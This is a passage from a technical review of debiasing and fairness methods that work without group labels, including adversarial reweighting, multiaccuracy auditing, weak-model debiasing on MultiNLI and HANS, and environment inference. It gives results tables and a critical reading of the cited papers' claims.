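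Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 (Adult), law school admission (LSAC) and reoffending (COMPAS). They removed race and sex from the data and tuned every method without group labels, except that one version of Hashimoto and colleagues' method kept its original tuning procedure. The scores are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance:

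| Dataset | Group | Standard training | Hashimoto and colleagues, original tuning | Hashimoto and colleagues, tuned on overall AUC | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Worst | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Adult | Smallest | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| LSAC | Worst | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| LSAC | Smallest | 0.824 | 0.677 | 0.729 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS | Worst | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |
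| COMPAS | Smallest | 0.774 | 0.593 | 0.704 | 0.785 |

Adversarial reweighting did better than the older method in every row. But it was only slightly better than standard training on LSAC, and on COMPAS the worst group did slightly worse than with standard training. The comparison also uses the older method for something it wasn't intended for. Hashimoto and colleagues had called it unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the minorities implied by high losses may differ from the groups known to suffer discrimination.

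The large gain on Adult seems to come mostly from balancing the classes. Only 23% of the people in that dataset are high earners, and the adversary gave high weights to all of them, including those the classifier already got right. The weights clustered around 1 and 4. If every high earner had a weight of 4 and everyone else a weight of 1, the high earners would have 54% of the total weight.

A comparison with methods that use group membership suggests the same. Weighting people by the rarity of their group raised the smallest group's AUC on Adult from 0.875 to 0.883. Weighting them by the rarity of their group and label together raised it to 0.932, close to the 0.942 that adversarial reweighting reached. Lahoti and colleagues did not test class balancing on its own.

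The method also requires the features to contain some information about the group. Lahoti and colleagues tested this by training a linear model to predict race and sex from the other features and the label. It predicted race with 90% accuracy on Adult, 94% on LSAC and 61% on COMPAS, and they offer the low COMPAS figure as a reason for the method's poor results there. But accuracy is a weak measure when one group is much larger. In another study's version of Adult, limited to Black and white people, about 90% were white, so guessing "white" every time would be about 90% accurate. The 84% accuracy for sex on Adult is more convincing, because only about two thirds of the people in that dataset are men.

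Limiting the weights to patterns gives only partial protection against wrong labels. When Lahoti and colleagues flipped labels at random, both methods performed worse. With $\alpha$ set to 0.2, the older method's performance dropped sharply once more than a fifth of the labels were wrong. At that point, wrong labels alone could make up the whole fraction of examples that the method upweights.

### Searching the errors for subgroups

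Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, correct a model after training and need access only to its predictions. A simple learning algorithm, the auditor, looks for a pattern in the errors on a small set of examples with correct task labels. A model with predictions $f(x)$ between 0 and 1 is *multiaccurate* if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(f(x) - y(x))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

for every function $c$ in a chosen collection. If $c$ is 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else, the condition limits how far the model overestimates the outcome for that subgroup. Including the negative of $c$ limits underestimates too. For a tenth of the population and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the average prediction can differ from the average outcome by at most 0.1.

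This condition is weaker than accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A model could satisfy it perfectly by predicting 0.5 for everyone in a subgroup where half the people have the outcome. Kim and colleagues can guarantee accuracy only if the collection includes a function that closely tracks the correct labels within the subgroup.

The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Fit the auditor to the errors $f(x) - y(x)$, over everyone and separately over the people the original model classified as positive and as negative.
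2. Stop if even the strongest pattern is within the tolerance.
3. Otherwise, shift the predictions to reduce that pattern, and audit again.

Isolated errors should have little influence, because the auditor, a ridge regression or a shallow decision tree, can fit only broad patterns. In theory, each round also uses fresh data, so a pattern that arose by chance in one sample is unlikely to reappear. When data is limited, Kim and colleagues suggest reusing one sample with added noise. They warn that the procedure eventually overfits if the auditor is too flexible.

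They tested it on classifying faces as male or female and on predicting income. The auditor had no labels for race or skin colour on the photographs, and no race or sex on Adult. LFW+a is a set of face photographs, and PPB is a smaller set that other researchers had deliberately balanced by gender and skin colour:

| Dataset | Group | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a | Black women | 20.4% | 8.2% |
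| LFW+a | Other women | 23.4% | 11.7% |
| LFW+a | Black men | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| LFW+a | Other men | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| PPB | Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% |
| PPB | Light-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| PPB | Dark-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| PPB | Light-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Adult | Black women | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Adult | Black men | 15.8% | 13.9% |
| Adult | White women | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| Adult | White men | 24.9% | 18.3% |

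The improvements for women are large, but errors on men rose in both sets of faces. The increase on PPB was a few photographs, but on LFW+a the error rate for men who are not Black rose fivefold. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that groups with high accuracy are not significantly affected. Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee they call "do no harm", but it allows a subgroup's error rate to triple, plus a further margin.

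An auditor gives every example a score, which a list of mistakes does not, and the scores help people see what the mistakes have in common. On PPB, the photographs with the highest scores in the first round were all of women, and those with the lowest were of men in suits. In the second round, the highest-scoring photographs were all of dark-skinned women. The features available to an audit affect what it can find. Kim and colleagues reached a final error rate of 12.5% for dark-skinned women with features from a network trained to compress and reconstruct faces, but 17.0% with features from a late layer of the gender classifier itself. The auditor had no labels for skin colour, but the people who balanced PPB had already decided that skin colour mattered.

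### What a fairness claim can rest on

Demographic labels were necessary for the main results in all of these papers. Lahoti and colleagues kept race and sex out of training and tuning but used them to calculate the scores. They acknowledge that evaluation is difficult in real applications that lack such data.

A low CVaR on new data is evidence that no group above a certain size has a high average loss, but the bound is often too loose to be useful. A successful multiaccuracy audit shows that the auditor found no large pattern in the errors. This could mean that the model works equally well for everyone, or that the features do not reveal group membership. A lender could not use either result to determine whether its model works as well for women as for men.

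High error is also an unreliable sign of disadvantage. On Adult, white men had the highest error rate and gained the most from the audit, while Black women had the lowest error rate and gained the least. This is probably because more white men earn over $50,000, which makes their incomes harder to predict. A method that protects whoever has the most errors would therefore focus on white men.

Even with complete labels, the worst-off group can be hard to identify. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, audited models on United States census survey data, with groups defined by race and sex together. The worst-off group was different in 58.4% of comparisons between two standard models that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of data. Tomar also hid the group labels from the mitigation methods to see how the audit's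 recommendation would change, but kept the true labels for evaluation throughout. With no labels at all, the available methods became identical to standard training, so there was nothing left to choose between.

Other recent methods still use demographic attributes to check their results. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) trains for unrecorded groups, then measures performance under several group definitions, each based on a different combination of sensitive attributes. Its worst-group results generally stayed strong. This is better evidence than a score for one set of groups, but it requires the attributes. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) removes sensitive attributes before training and reports better fairness and accuracy than a clustering method in most comparisons on five datasets. But it chose the settings that scored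 highest on its own fairness measure, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

Organisations without demographic labels can try to estimate them. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines this practice in insurance, where analysts infer race from other information. An audit can understate or overstate the real disparity if the inferred race correlates with price differences that remain after adjusting for other factors.

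*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) instead combines a company's own records with public data. For example, a lender might know its decisions by postcode, and a census might give the racial make-up of each postcode. Many combinations of race and decision would fit both sources, and the method finds them all to give a range for the disparity. A wide range at least shows how uncertain the disparity is. A trusted third party could also hold the demographic data and run the evaluation without disclosing anyone's race to the company, although *Beyond Internal Data* notes that such data remains difficult to access in practice.

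## Language inference: testing whether a weak model's bias is also the main model's

In Just Train Twice, both models are ordinary networks, and the first differs mainly in how long it trains. Language researchers have often used a much weaker first model, reasoning that a model with little capacity or little data can learn only the bias. This adds the assumption that the stronger model, or *main model*, has the same bias, which may be false even if the weak model's mistakes reveal its own bias.

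Most of the tests use *natural language inference*, the sentence-pair task in MultiNLI. The first sentence of each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

Negation words are one misleading cue in MultiNLI. Another is word overlap, because a hypothesis that shares many words with its premise is often entailed by it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, described three shortcuts of this kind and counted the training pairs for and against each:

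| Shortcut: assume entailment if the hypothesis... | A pair it gets wrong | Pairs for | Pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

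Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. Only 261 of the roughly 393,000 training pairs directly contradict even the broadest shortcut. About half of those have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model could classify them correctly by learning another shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to expose these shortcuts. Its 30,000 pairs come from templates, and every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in exactly half of the pairs. The rest are labeled "non-entailment", which combines "contradiction" and "neutral". A model that relied on word overlap would answer "entailment" every time and score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second.

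Four models trained on MultiNLI did almost exactly that. They were nearly perfect on the entailed pairs and mostly scored below 10% on the rest. BERT, the strongest, scored 0% on pairs where the subject and object of the first sentence were swapped in the second.

### Three kinds of weak model

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) weakened a copy of BERT by limiting its training data. They trained it for three epochs on 2,000 random MultiNLI pairs and used its predictions on the remaining pairs. They chose these settings without using HANS, requiring an accuracy of about 60–70% on unseen training pairs and high confidence in over 90% of predictions. In a preliminary experiment, they had inserted into some hypotheses a number that usually indicated the correct label. Early in training, BERT was right on almost every test pair where the number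 indicated the correct label and wrong on almost every pair where it indicated an incorrect one.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, instead limited the weak model's size. They trained TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, on the full dataset. It reached 67% accuracy, compared with 84% for the main model, BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters.

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, call an example "forgettable" if a model classifies it correctly during training and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right. Over five epochs, 63,390 pairs were forgettable for a simple model that averages word vectors and so ignores word order. After training BERT on all the data, they trained it for three more epochs on these pairs alone.

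Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, TinyBERT predicted "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation word. In another 43%, it predicted "entailment" and the two sentences shared at least five words. The confident errors therefore reflected two biases equally. They were also a small fraction of TinyBERT's errors, which would total around 130,000 if it was about as accurate on its training data as on new data.

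The evidence from the larger set of forgettable pairs is less clear. In MultiNLI as a whole, 31.5% of contradictions contain one of six common negation-related words, compared with 10.4% of other pairs. Among the forgettable pairs, the figures were 9.9% and 11.5%. The correlation between these words and contradiction had nearly disappeared, which is desirable for a second round of training. But about nine in ten of the forgettable pairs contained none of the six words, so a misleading negation word cannot explain most of the errors.

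### Reweighting and products of predictions

Let $p_b$ be the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label, and $p_d$ the probability from the main model. *Example reweighting* multiplies each example's ordinary loss by $1 - p_b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1 - p_b)\log p_d.$$

*Product-of-experts* training multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label $k$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

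$$p_{\text{product}}(k) = \frac{p_b(k)\,p_d(k)}{\sum_j p_b(j)\,p_d(j)}.$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy of this combined prediction but updates only the main model. After training, the main model makes predictions without the weak model.

Take the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", with "neutral" as the correct label. The models might predict:

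| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Main model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.885 | 0.098 | 0.016 |

The main model is already right, but the combined prediction is badly wrong. The gradient on the main model's score for "neutral" has a magnitude of one minus the combined probability of "neutral", or 0.90, compared with 0.40 in ordinary training. Reweighting gives $0.95 \times 0.40$, or 0.38. The product favours "neutral" over "entailment" only if the main model assigns "neutral" more than 18 times the probability it assigns "entailment".

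If the premise were "The judge was paid by the actor", the correct label would be "entailment". Suppose the weak model again gives that label 0.90 and the main model gives it 0.60. Both methods reduce the push from 0.40 to about 0.04. So the two methods have almost the same effect when the weak model is right, but the product gives a much larger push when the weak model is confidently wrong.

Utama and colleagues also tested *confidence regularisation*, which trains the main model to match an ordinary BERT's predictions after making them less certain wherever the weak model is confidently right. With $p_b = 0.9$, for example, a prediction of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 becomes roughly 0.42, 0.31 and 0.27. The main model still learns from these examples, but is trained to be less confident about them.

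### Accuracy on MultiNLI and HANS

| Experiment | Method | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | Standard training | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Utama and colleagues | Reweighting | 81.4% | 68.6% |
| Utama and colleagues | Product | 80.7% | 68.5% |
| Utama and colleagues | Confidence regularisation | 83.9% | 67.7% |
| Sanh and colleagues | Standard training | 84.5% | 62.4% |
| Sanh and colleagues | Product | 81.4% | 68.8% |
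| Sanh and colleagues | Product plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 67.9% |
| Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | Standard training | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | Extra training on forgettable pairs | 83.1% | 70.5% |
| Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | Extra training on as many random pairs | 84.3% | 63.6% |

(The HANS figures for Sanh and colleagues are averages of their scores on its two halves.)

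All three kinds of weak model raised HANS accuracy by five to eight points and lowered MultiNLI accuracy by up to four points. The random pairs hardly helped, so the choice of examples mattered. Utama and colleagues' methods did about as well on HANS as versions designed to counter word overlap, which scored between 67.9% and 69.2%.

After standard training, Sanh and colleagues' BERT answered "entailment" for 98% of the entailed pairs in HANS and 73% of the non-entailed pairs. After product training, it did so for 81% and 44%. The gap grew from 25 points to 38, so the model had become better at telling the two apart. But it also answered "entailment" less often on both halves, which accounts for part of its 30-point gain on the non-entailed half.

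A stronger weak model exaggerated this effect. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed half of HANS, but 3% on the entailed half and 28% on MultiNLI, where random guessing would get about 33%. This model would have looked like the best of all if it had been tested only on the non-entailed half, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

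The gains also depended on which bias the test targeted. MultiNLI has a "hard" test set of pairs that a model cannot classify from the hypothesis alone. Many of TinyBERT's confident mistakes involved negation in the hypothesis, but training with the product did not improve accuracy on this set, which was 76.5%, compared with 77.0% under standard training. The main model may still have relied less on the hypothesis, since its overall accuracy fell further, by three points.

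Utama and colleagues also tested their models on four other inference datasets. Confidence regularisation with the weak model improved accuracy by 3.0 points on one and by about half a point on each of the other three. The version designed to counter word overlap raised accuracy on two and lowered it slightly on the other two. This is modest evidence that a weak model is less likely than a hand-built one to fix one bias at the expense of others.

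They also tried *annealing*, which gradually restores the weight of the examples that the weak model gets right. It recovered 1.2 points on MultiNLI for the product method but lost 1.7 on HANS. On a paraphrase task, restoring the full weights by the end returned performance to that of standard training, so the main model could evidently still pick up the bias late in training.

### Comparing the two models word by word

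These methods reduce the weight of examples that the weak model classifies correctly, on the assumption that the main model would use the same shortcut on them. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this assumption directly on MultiNLI and FEVER, a dataset in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar compared their main model, a BERT-base with standard training, with two biased models. One was TinyBERT, trained as in Sanh and colleagues' experiments, and the other was a BERT that saw only the hypothesis or the claim. Each comparison covered the validation examples that the main model and the biased model both classified correctly, which they call "easy".

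For each easy example, they deleted one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and measured how much the model's score for the correct label fell:

$$e_f(x_{ij}) = f(x_i)_{y_i} - f(x_i \setminus x_{ij})_{y_i}.$$

Here $f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is model $f$'s score for the correct label $y_i$ on example $x_i$, and $x_{ij}$ is the deleted token. This produces a list of effects for each model. They calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is high when the same tokens matter to both models in similar proportions. When one model saw only part of the input, they compared only the tokens in that part.

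To decide how low a similarity counted as a real difference, two people examined the deletion effects for 1,000 examples, 250 for each combination of dataset and biased model. They judged whether the models had used similar evidence, and agreed on about 90% of the examples they both labelled. Cosine similarity matched these judgements closely, with AUCs from 0.925 to 0.974. Amirkhani and Pilehvar used the judgements to set a threshold for each combination and applied it to all the easy examples:

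| Dataset | Biased model | Easy examples | Share of validation set | Handled differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Hypothesis only | 5,381 | 54.8% | 1,723 (32.0%) |
| MultiNLI | TinyBERT | 6,090 | 62.0% | 1,973 (32.4%) |
| FEVER | Claim only | 12,627 | 63.1% | 3,794 (30.0%) |
| FEVER | TinyBERT | 13,328 | 66.6% | 6,599 (49.5%) |

In one MultiNLI example, the biased model relied mainly on the word "never" to predict a contradiction. The main model also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis, which is much closer to comparing what the sentences mean. Giving this example less weight would discourage the main model from learning something useful.

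TinyBERT was a particularly poor guide on FEVER. Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest that this explains why Sanh and colleagues' product method with TinyBERT had scored only 60.0% on a version of FEVER built to remove cues in the claims. Standard training scored 55.1% on that version, and earlier work with a claim-only model had reached 66.3%.

The assumption was still right more often than wrong, since the models used similar evidence on about two thirds of the easy examples in three of the four comparisons. The shared evidence may not have been a shortcut, though, because two models can also agree by using the right words. Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out that even when the models use different evidence, the main model might rely on another bias.

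The human check is also limited because the annotators judged the models from the deletion effects. Their agreement supports cosine similarity as a summary of those effects, but it doesn't confirm that deleting words reveals what a model relies on, since a missing word may affect a model for other reasons.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar propose weighting examples partly by their labels. The main model most often differed from the biased one on supported claims in FEVER, and on entailments when the biased model was given only the MultiNLI hypothesis. On contradictions, it relied heavily on the same cues. A method could therefore downweight supported claims less than refuted ones. Amirkhani and Pilehvar did not train a model this way, so their conclusion that current methods are "an unnecessary waste of training data" remains untested. The main model might learn enough from the other examples anyway.

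### What debiased models rely on instead

Amirkhani and Pilehvar examined a main model before debiasing. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) examined what changes after debiasing. They built six small tasks with two artificial biases, independent of each other and of the real answer, and debiased BERT against only one of the biases.

Three tasks use pairs of number sequences. The model has to compare their first numbers, compare the sums of their first five numbers, or decide whether either sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other three use sentences, and the model has to recognise synonyms, follow "and" and "or", or work out whom a pronoun refers to. In the synonym task, the targeted bias is that each label goes with a particular verb. The hidden bias is whether the two sentences begin with the same phrase.

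They measured how often the model's answer matched the one suggested by each bias. A value of 0.5 means that the bias has no influence, and 1 means that it determines every answer:

| Task | Targeted bias, standard | Targeted bias, product | Hidden bias, standard | Hidden bias, reweighting | Hidden bias, product | Hidden bias, confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first number | 0.986 | 0.502 | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
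| Larger sum | 0.978 | 0.499 | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Divisibility | 0.979 | 0.502 | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
| Synonyms | 0.902 | 0.495 | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| "And" and "or" | 0.847 | 0.495 | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Pronouns | 0.924 | 0.477 | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

The product method and reweighting both removed nearly all reliance on the targeted bias, but they increased reliance on the hidden bias in all six tasks. Confidence regularisation increased reliance on the hidden bias in three tasks and reduced it in three, which doesn't fit the paper's claim of a consistent increase.

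After product training, the synonym model's answers followed the hidden bias every time that bias was present, and its accuracy on pairs with neither bias rose only from 67.6% to 70.1%. Testing it only on a challenge set for the targeted bias would have made it look much improved. On the pronoun task, accuracy on examples without the biases stayed at about 50%, the same as random guessing, with every training method.

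In a second experiment, the data contained only the targeted bias. Product training improved accuracy from 86.7% to 95.2% when the task was to compare first numbers, but accuracy on the divisibility task stayed at 50%. Removing a shortcut seems to help only if the model can learn the task without it.

These tests gave the debiasing methods exact information about the targeted bias instead of training a weak model to find it. A trained weak model might detect both biases, as TinyBERT did with negation and word overlap, and the main model would then be less likely to switch from one to the other. The risk is from biases that the weak model misses but the main model can learn. Ravichander and colleagues found the same pattern with DeBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT.

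### Training data without counterexamples

Weak-model methods also need enough training examples that contradict the bias. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, propose removing those examples from the training data to create a harder test of robustness. They train a model only on "biased" examples and test it on "anti-biased" ones.

One of their procedures groups examples by how a trained model represents them. Within each group, it treats examples with the most common label as biased and the rest as anti-biased. In MultiNLI, it classed 79% of the training pairs as biased. They trained RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, on these pairs and, separately, on a random selection of the same size. The model scored 2.9% on the non-entailed half of HANS after training on the biased pairs and 55.7% after training on the random ones. Training on the biased pairs lowered its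 accuracy on the ordinary MultiNLI test by only a few points, so that test would hardly have shown the change.

Reif and Schwartz then applied Utama and colleagues' reweighting to the biased training set. Accuracy on the anti-biased MultiNLI test rose from 50.5% to 50.7%, compared with 71.9% for standard training on all the data. On a dataset of paired questions, it rose from 31.3% to 33.1%, compared with 73.5% with all the data. Putting back a fifth of the missing examples closed about half of the gap. The weak model can't make up for missing counterexamples because it only raises the influence of those still in the training set.

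### Evidence from larger language models

Language models are now far larger than BERT, but some recent work on these methods still uses small ones. *DBR* (2025) compares reweighting, products of experts and confidence regularisation on BERT-base. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses ELECTRA-small and sets its weights with a hypothesis-only model.

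*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) provides indirect evidence. It tested three large language models on HANS and on new datasets that combine several simple biases. All three did much worse on the new datasets, and worst on the one with the most biases. Larger models generally did better. Existing debiasing methods improved on plain prompting but still performed poorly on examples with many biases. Even for a large model, then, a good HANS score is weak evidence that it can ignore simple cues.

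*Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned large models and tested them on HANS and on PAWS, a set of paraphrase questions where word overlap is misleading. A method based on prior knowledge of the bias did worse on PAWS than ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's own method, which looks for biases automatically, improved results on both tests. This supports not specifying the bias in advance, but it does not show that a weak model's errors would reveal the right bias. Amirkhani and Pilehvar compared TinyBERT with BERT-base and found that the two models relied on different evidence for a third to a half of the answers both got right. The same comparison between a small network and a large language model would be a more direct test.

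## Environment inference: when errors cannot say which feature is the bias

The best case for an error-based method is a first model that relies on only one feature, so that its errors are exactly the examples that contradict that feature. Even then, the errors don't reveal whether the feature is a bias or the feature the model is supposed to learn. A model that recognised birds perfectly would still make errors on mislabelled photographs, and a method that treated those errors as evidence of bias would train the next model to ignore birds. Environment inference, which divides the training data according to a model's predictions, makes this problem easy to see.

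### Splitting the data by a model's predictions

The method builds on *invariant learning*, which uses training data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals or cameras, and looks for features that predict the label equally well in all of them. If $\Phi(x)$ is what the model extracts from input $x$, the requirement for any two environments $e_1$ and $e_2$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_2] \quad \text{for every } h.$$

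*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) turns this into a training objective:

$$\sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w}\, R^e(w\Phi)\big\|_{w=1} \Big).$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $w$ multiplies the model's output. The gradient is large if making all the model's predictions more confident, or all of them less confident, would lower the loss in that environment. Suppose colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. A model that predicts the label from colour with 85% confidence, the average of the two rates, is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so the penalty is nonzero in both.

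Often nobody has recorded the environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed creating them from the predictions of a *reference model*, which plays the same part as the identification model in Just Train Twice:

1. Train the reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually by standard training, and freeze it.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments so that the frozen model's IRM penalty is as large as possible.
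3. Train a new model on the two environments, using IRM or group DRO.

In the second step, each example has a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and the algorithm chooses these probabilities to maximise

$$\sum_{e \in \{1,2\}} \Big\| \nabla_{w}\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_i q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w\tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i\big) \Big\|_{w=1}.$$

With two classes and one score per example, raising $w$ lowers the loss on every example the model classifies correctly and raises it on every example the model gets wrong. These effects cancel when both kinds of example are in the same environment, so the best split, the one with the largest penalty, puts all the correctly classified examples in one environment and all the errors in the other.

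The second environment is then the same as the error set in Just Train Twice. Creager and colleagues noticed this overlap when they used a simplified version of the second step. Just Train Twice upweights the errors, while IRM is used to find a rule that holds in both environments.

### Digits in two colours

The standard test is a two-colour version of Colored MNIST. The label records whether a handwritten digit is below 5, but the dataset's makers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape matches the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and colour matches the (possibly flipped) label 85% of the time on average. The table gives the expected counts for this dataset, and for a hypothetical one where colour matches only 65% of the time:

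| Features that match the label | Images per 10,000, colour at 85% | Images per 10,000, colour at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 6,375 | 4,875 |
| Shape only | 1,125 | 2,625 |
| Colour only | 2,125 | 1,625 |
| Neither | 375 | 875 |

When colour matches the label for 85% of images, a model given both features is most accurate if it follows colour whenever the two disagree. It then classifies 8,500 images correctly and 1,500 incorrectly, and these two groups serve as the environments. Colour matches the label for every image in the first and none in the second. Shape matches the label for 75% of the images in each (6,375 of 8,500 and 1,125 of 1,500), so IRM drops colour and keeps shape, as intended.

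If colour instead matches the label for 65% of the images, the model does best by following shape, and its 2,500 errors are exactly the images with flipped labels. Shape then matches the label for all the correct answers and none of the errors, while colour matches it for 65% of the images in both environments. The same procedure now drops shape and keeps colour.

Creager and colleagues tested a similar change by keeping colour's reliability at 85% and varying the proportion of flipped labels. By the arithmetic above, shape becomes the more reliable feature when fewer than 15% of labels are flipped. With more than 20% flipped, their method matched or beat IRM with the dataset's original environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than standard training. Below 10% it failed, although standard training did well there.

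The change was more gradual than the arithmetic predicts, perhaps because a real network still uses colour to some extent when shape is slightly more reliable. The method worked at every noise level when a rule that used only colour replaced the reference model. With the original reference model, the method failed at low noise because the model had learned the intended feature, and trying to debias that model would have made it much worse.

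### Results on the benchmarks

| Dataset | Measure | Standard training | Environment inference | Recorded environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-colour digits | Test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

In the digit test set, colour matches the label 10% of the time, so a model that follows colour gets about 10% right. Even a perfect shape classifier can't exceed 75%. Environment inference beat IRM with the original environments because the environments it inferred differed more from each other. Colour matched the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two original environments, compared with 0% and 100% in an ideal inferred split.

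On Waterbirds, most images from the two bias-conflicting groups ended up in the same inferred environment. The reference model trained for only one pass through the data, and training it for longer gave worse results.

On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues tuned the reference model using worst-group validation accuracy, and the selected model gave every comment the same label. The inferred environments were therefore just the toxic and non-toxic comments, so the result has little to do with the identities mentioned in them. Just Train Twice had ended up with nearly the same split here.

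They also altered the Adult income data so that race and sex together strongly predicted income in training, but this relationship was reversed in testing. Standard training scored 31.1%, Lahoti and colleagues' adversarial reweighting 61.3%, and environment inference 78.8%. But they chose each method's settings using the test data, so all three scores are optimistic.

With the usual $q = 0.7$, Learning from Failure scored 90.0% on the test set of the two-colour digits, well above the 75% possible from shape. Its training accuracy was 15.0%, because it had learned to predict the opposite of what colour suggested. Too much weight on the errors can cause this. By the counts above, shape is the best single guide to the label if each of the 1,500 errors counts between about 2 and 17 times as much as each other example. Above that range, the opposite of colour is better. This would have seemed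 the best method from the test score alone.

### Two worlds with the same training data

With colour at 85%, environment inference gives the right answer only if shape is the intended feature. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, showed that the training data can't settle this. They described two ways to produce the data, each with two environments of equal size:

| Process | Shape matches label, environment 1 | Shape matches label, environment 2 | Colour matches label, environment 1 | Colour matches label, environment 2 |
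|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape determines the label | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Colour determines the label | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

In the first process, the label comes from shape with some noise, and colour then depends on the label. The second process swaps shape and colour. If the two environments are mixed with no record of each image's source, both processes give the same proportions of every combination of shape, colour and label, as shown in the 85% column above. A method that uses only images and labels must treat the two cases alike, so it can't learn the intended feature in both.

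Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested models on images where the unintended feature matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Uses recorded environments | Test accuracy, shape intended | Test accuracy, colour intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

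Environment inference chose shape both times. Only IRM, which knew the environments, did well on both datasets. (Learning from Failure scored 21.2% here and 90.0% in the earlier experiment on the same kind of data, so its results evidently depend heavily on the details of training.)

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem in *ZIN* generalizes this example. The label is $Y = g(X_v, \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise and $X_v$ are the intended features, which Lin and colleagues define as the direct causes of the label. The model's input is $X = q(X_v, X_s)$, where $X_s$ are spurious features and $q$ may scramble the features but loses no information.

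Under these conditions, provided that the spurious features are related to the label, another process can generate exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels with different intended features, at least one of which was spurious in the original. (The paper writes the proviso as $P(X_s, Y) \neq 0$, which presumably means that the two are statistically related.)

The proof relies on the fact that any joint distribution can be factored in more than one order. With one feature of each kind,

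$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\, P(Y \mid X_s)\, P(X_v \mid Y, X_s).$$

The right-hand side describes a process that draws the spurious feature first, generates the label from it, and then generates the other feature from both. The resulting data have the same distribution as the original data, but $X_s$ is now the cause of the label. Even unlimited data of the same kind therefore can't show which process generated them.

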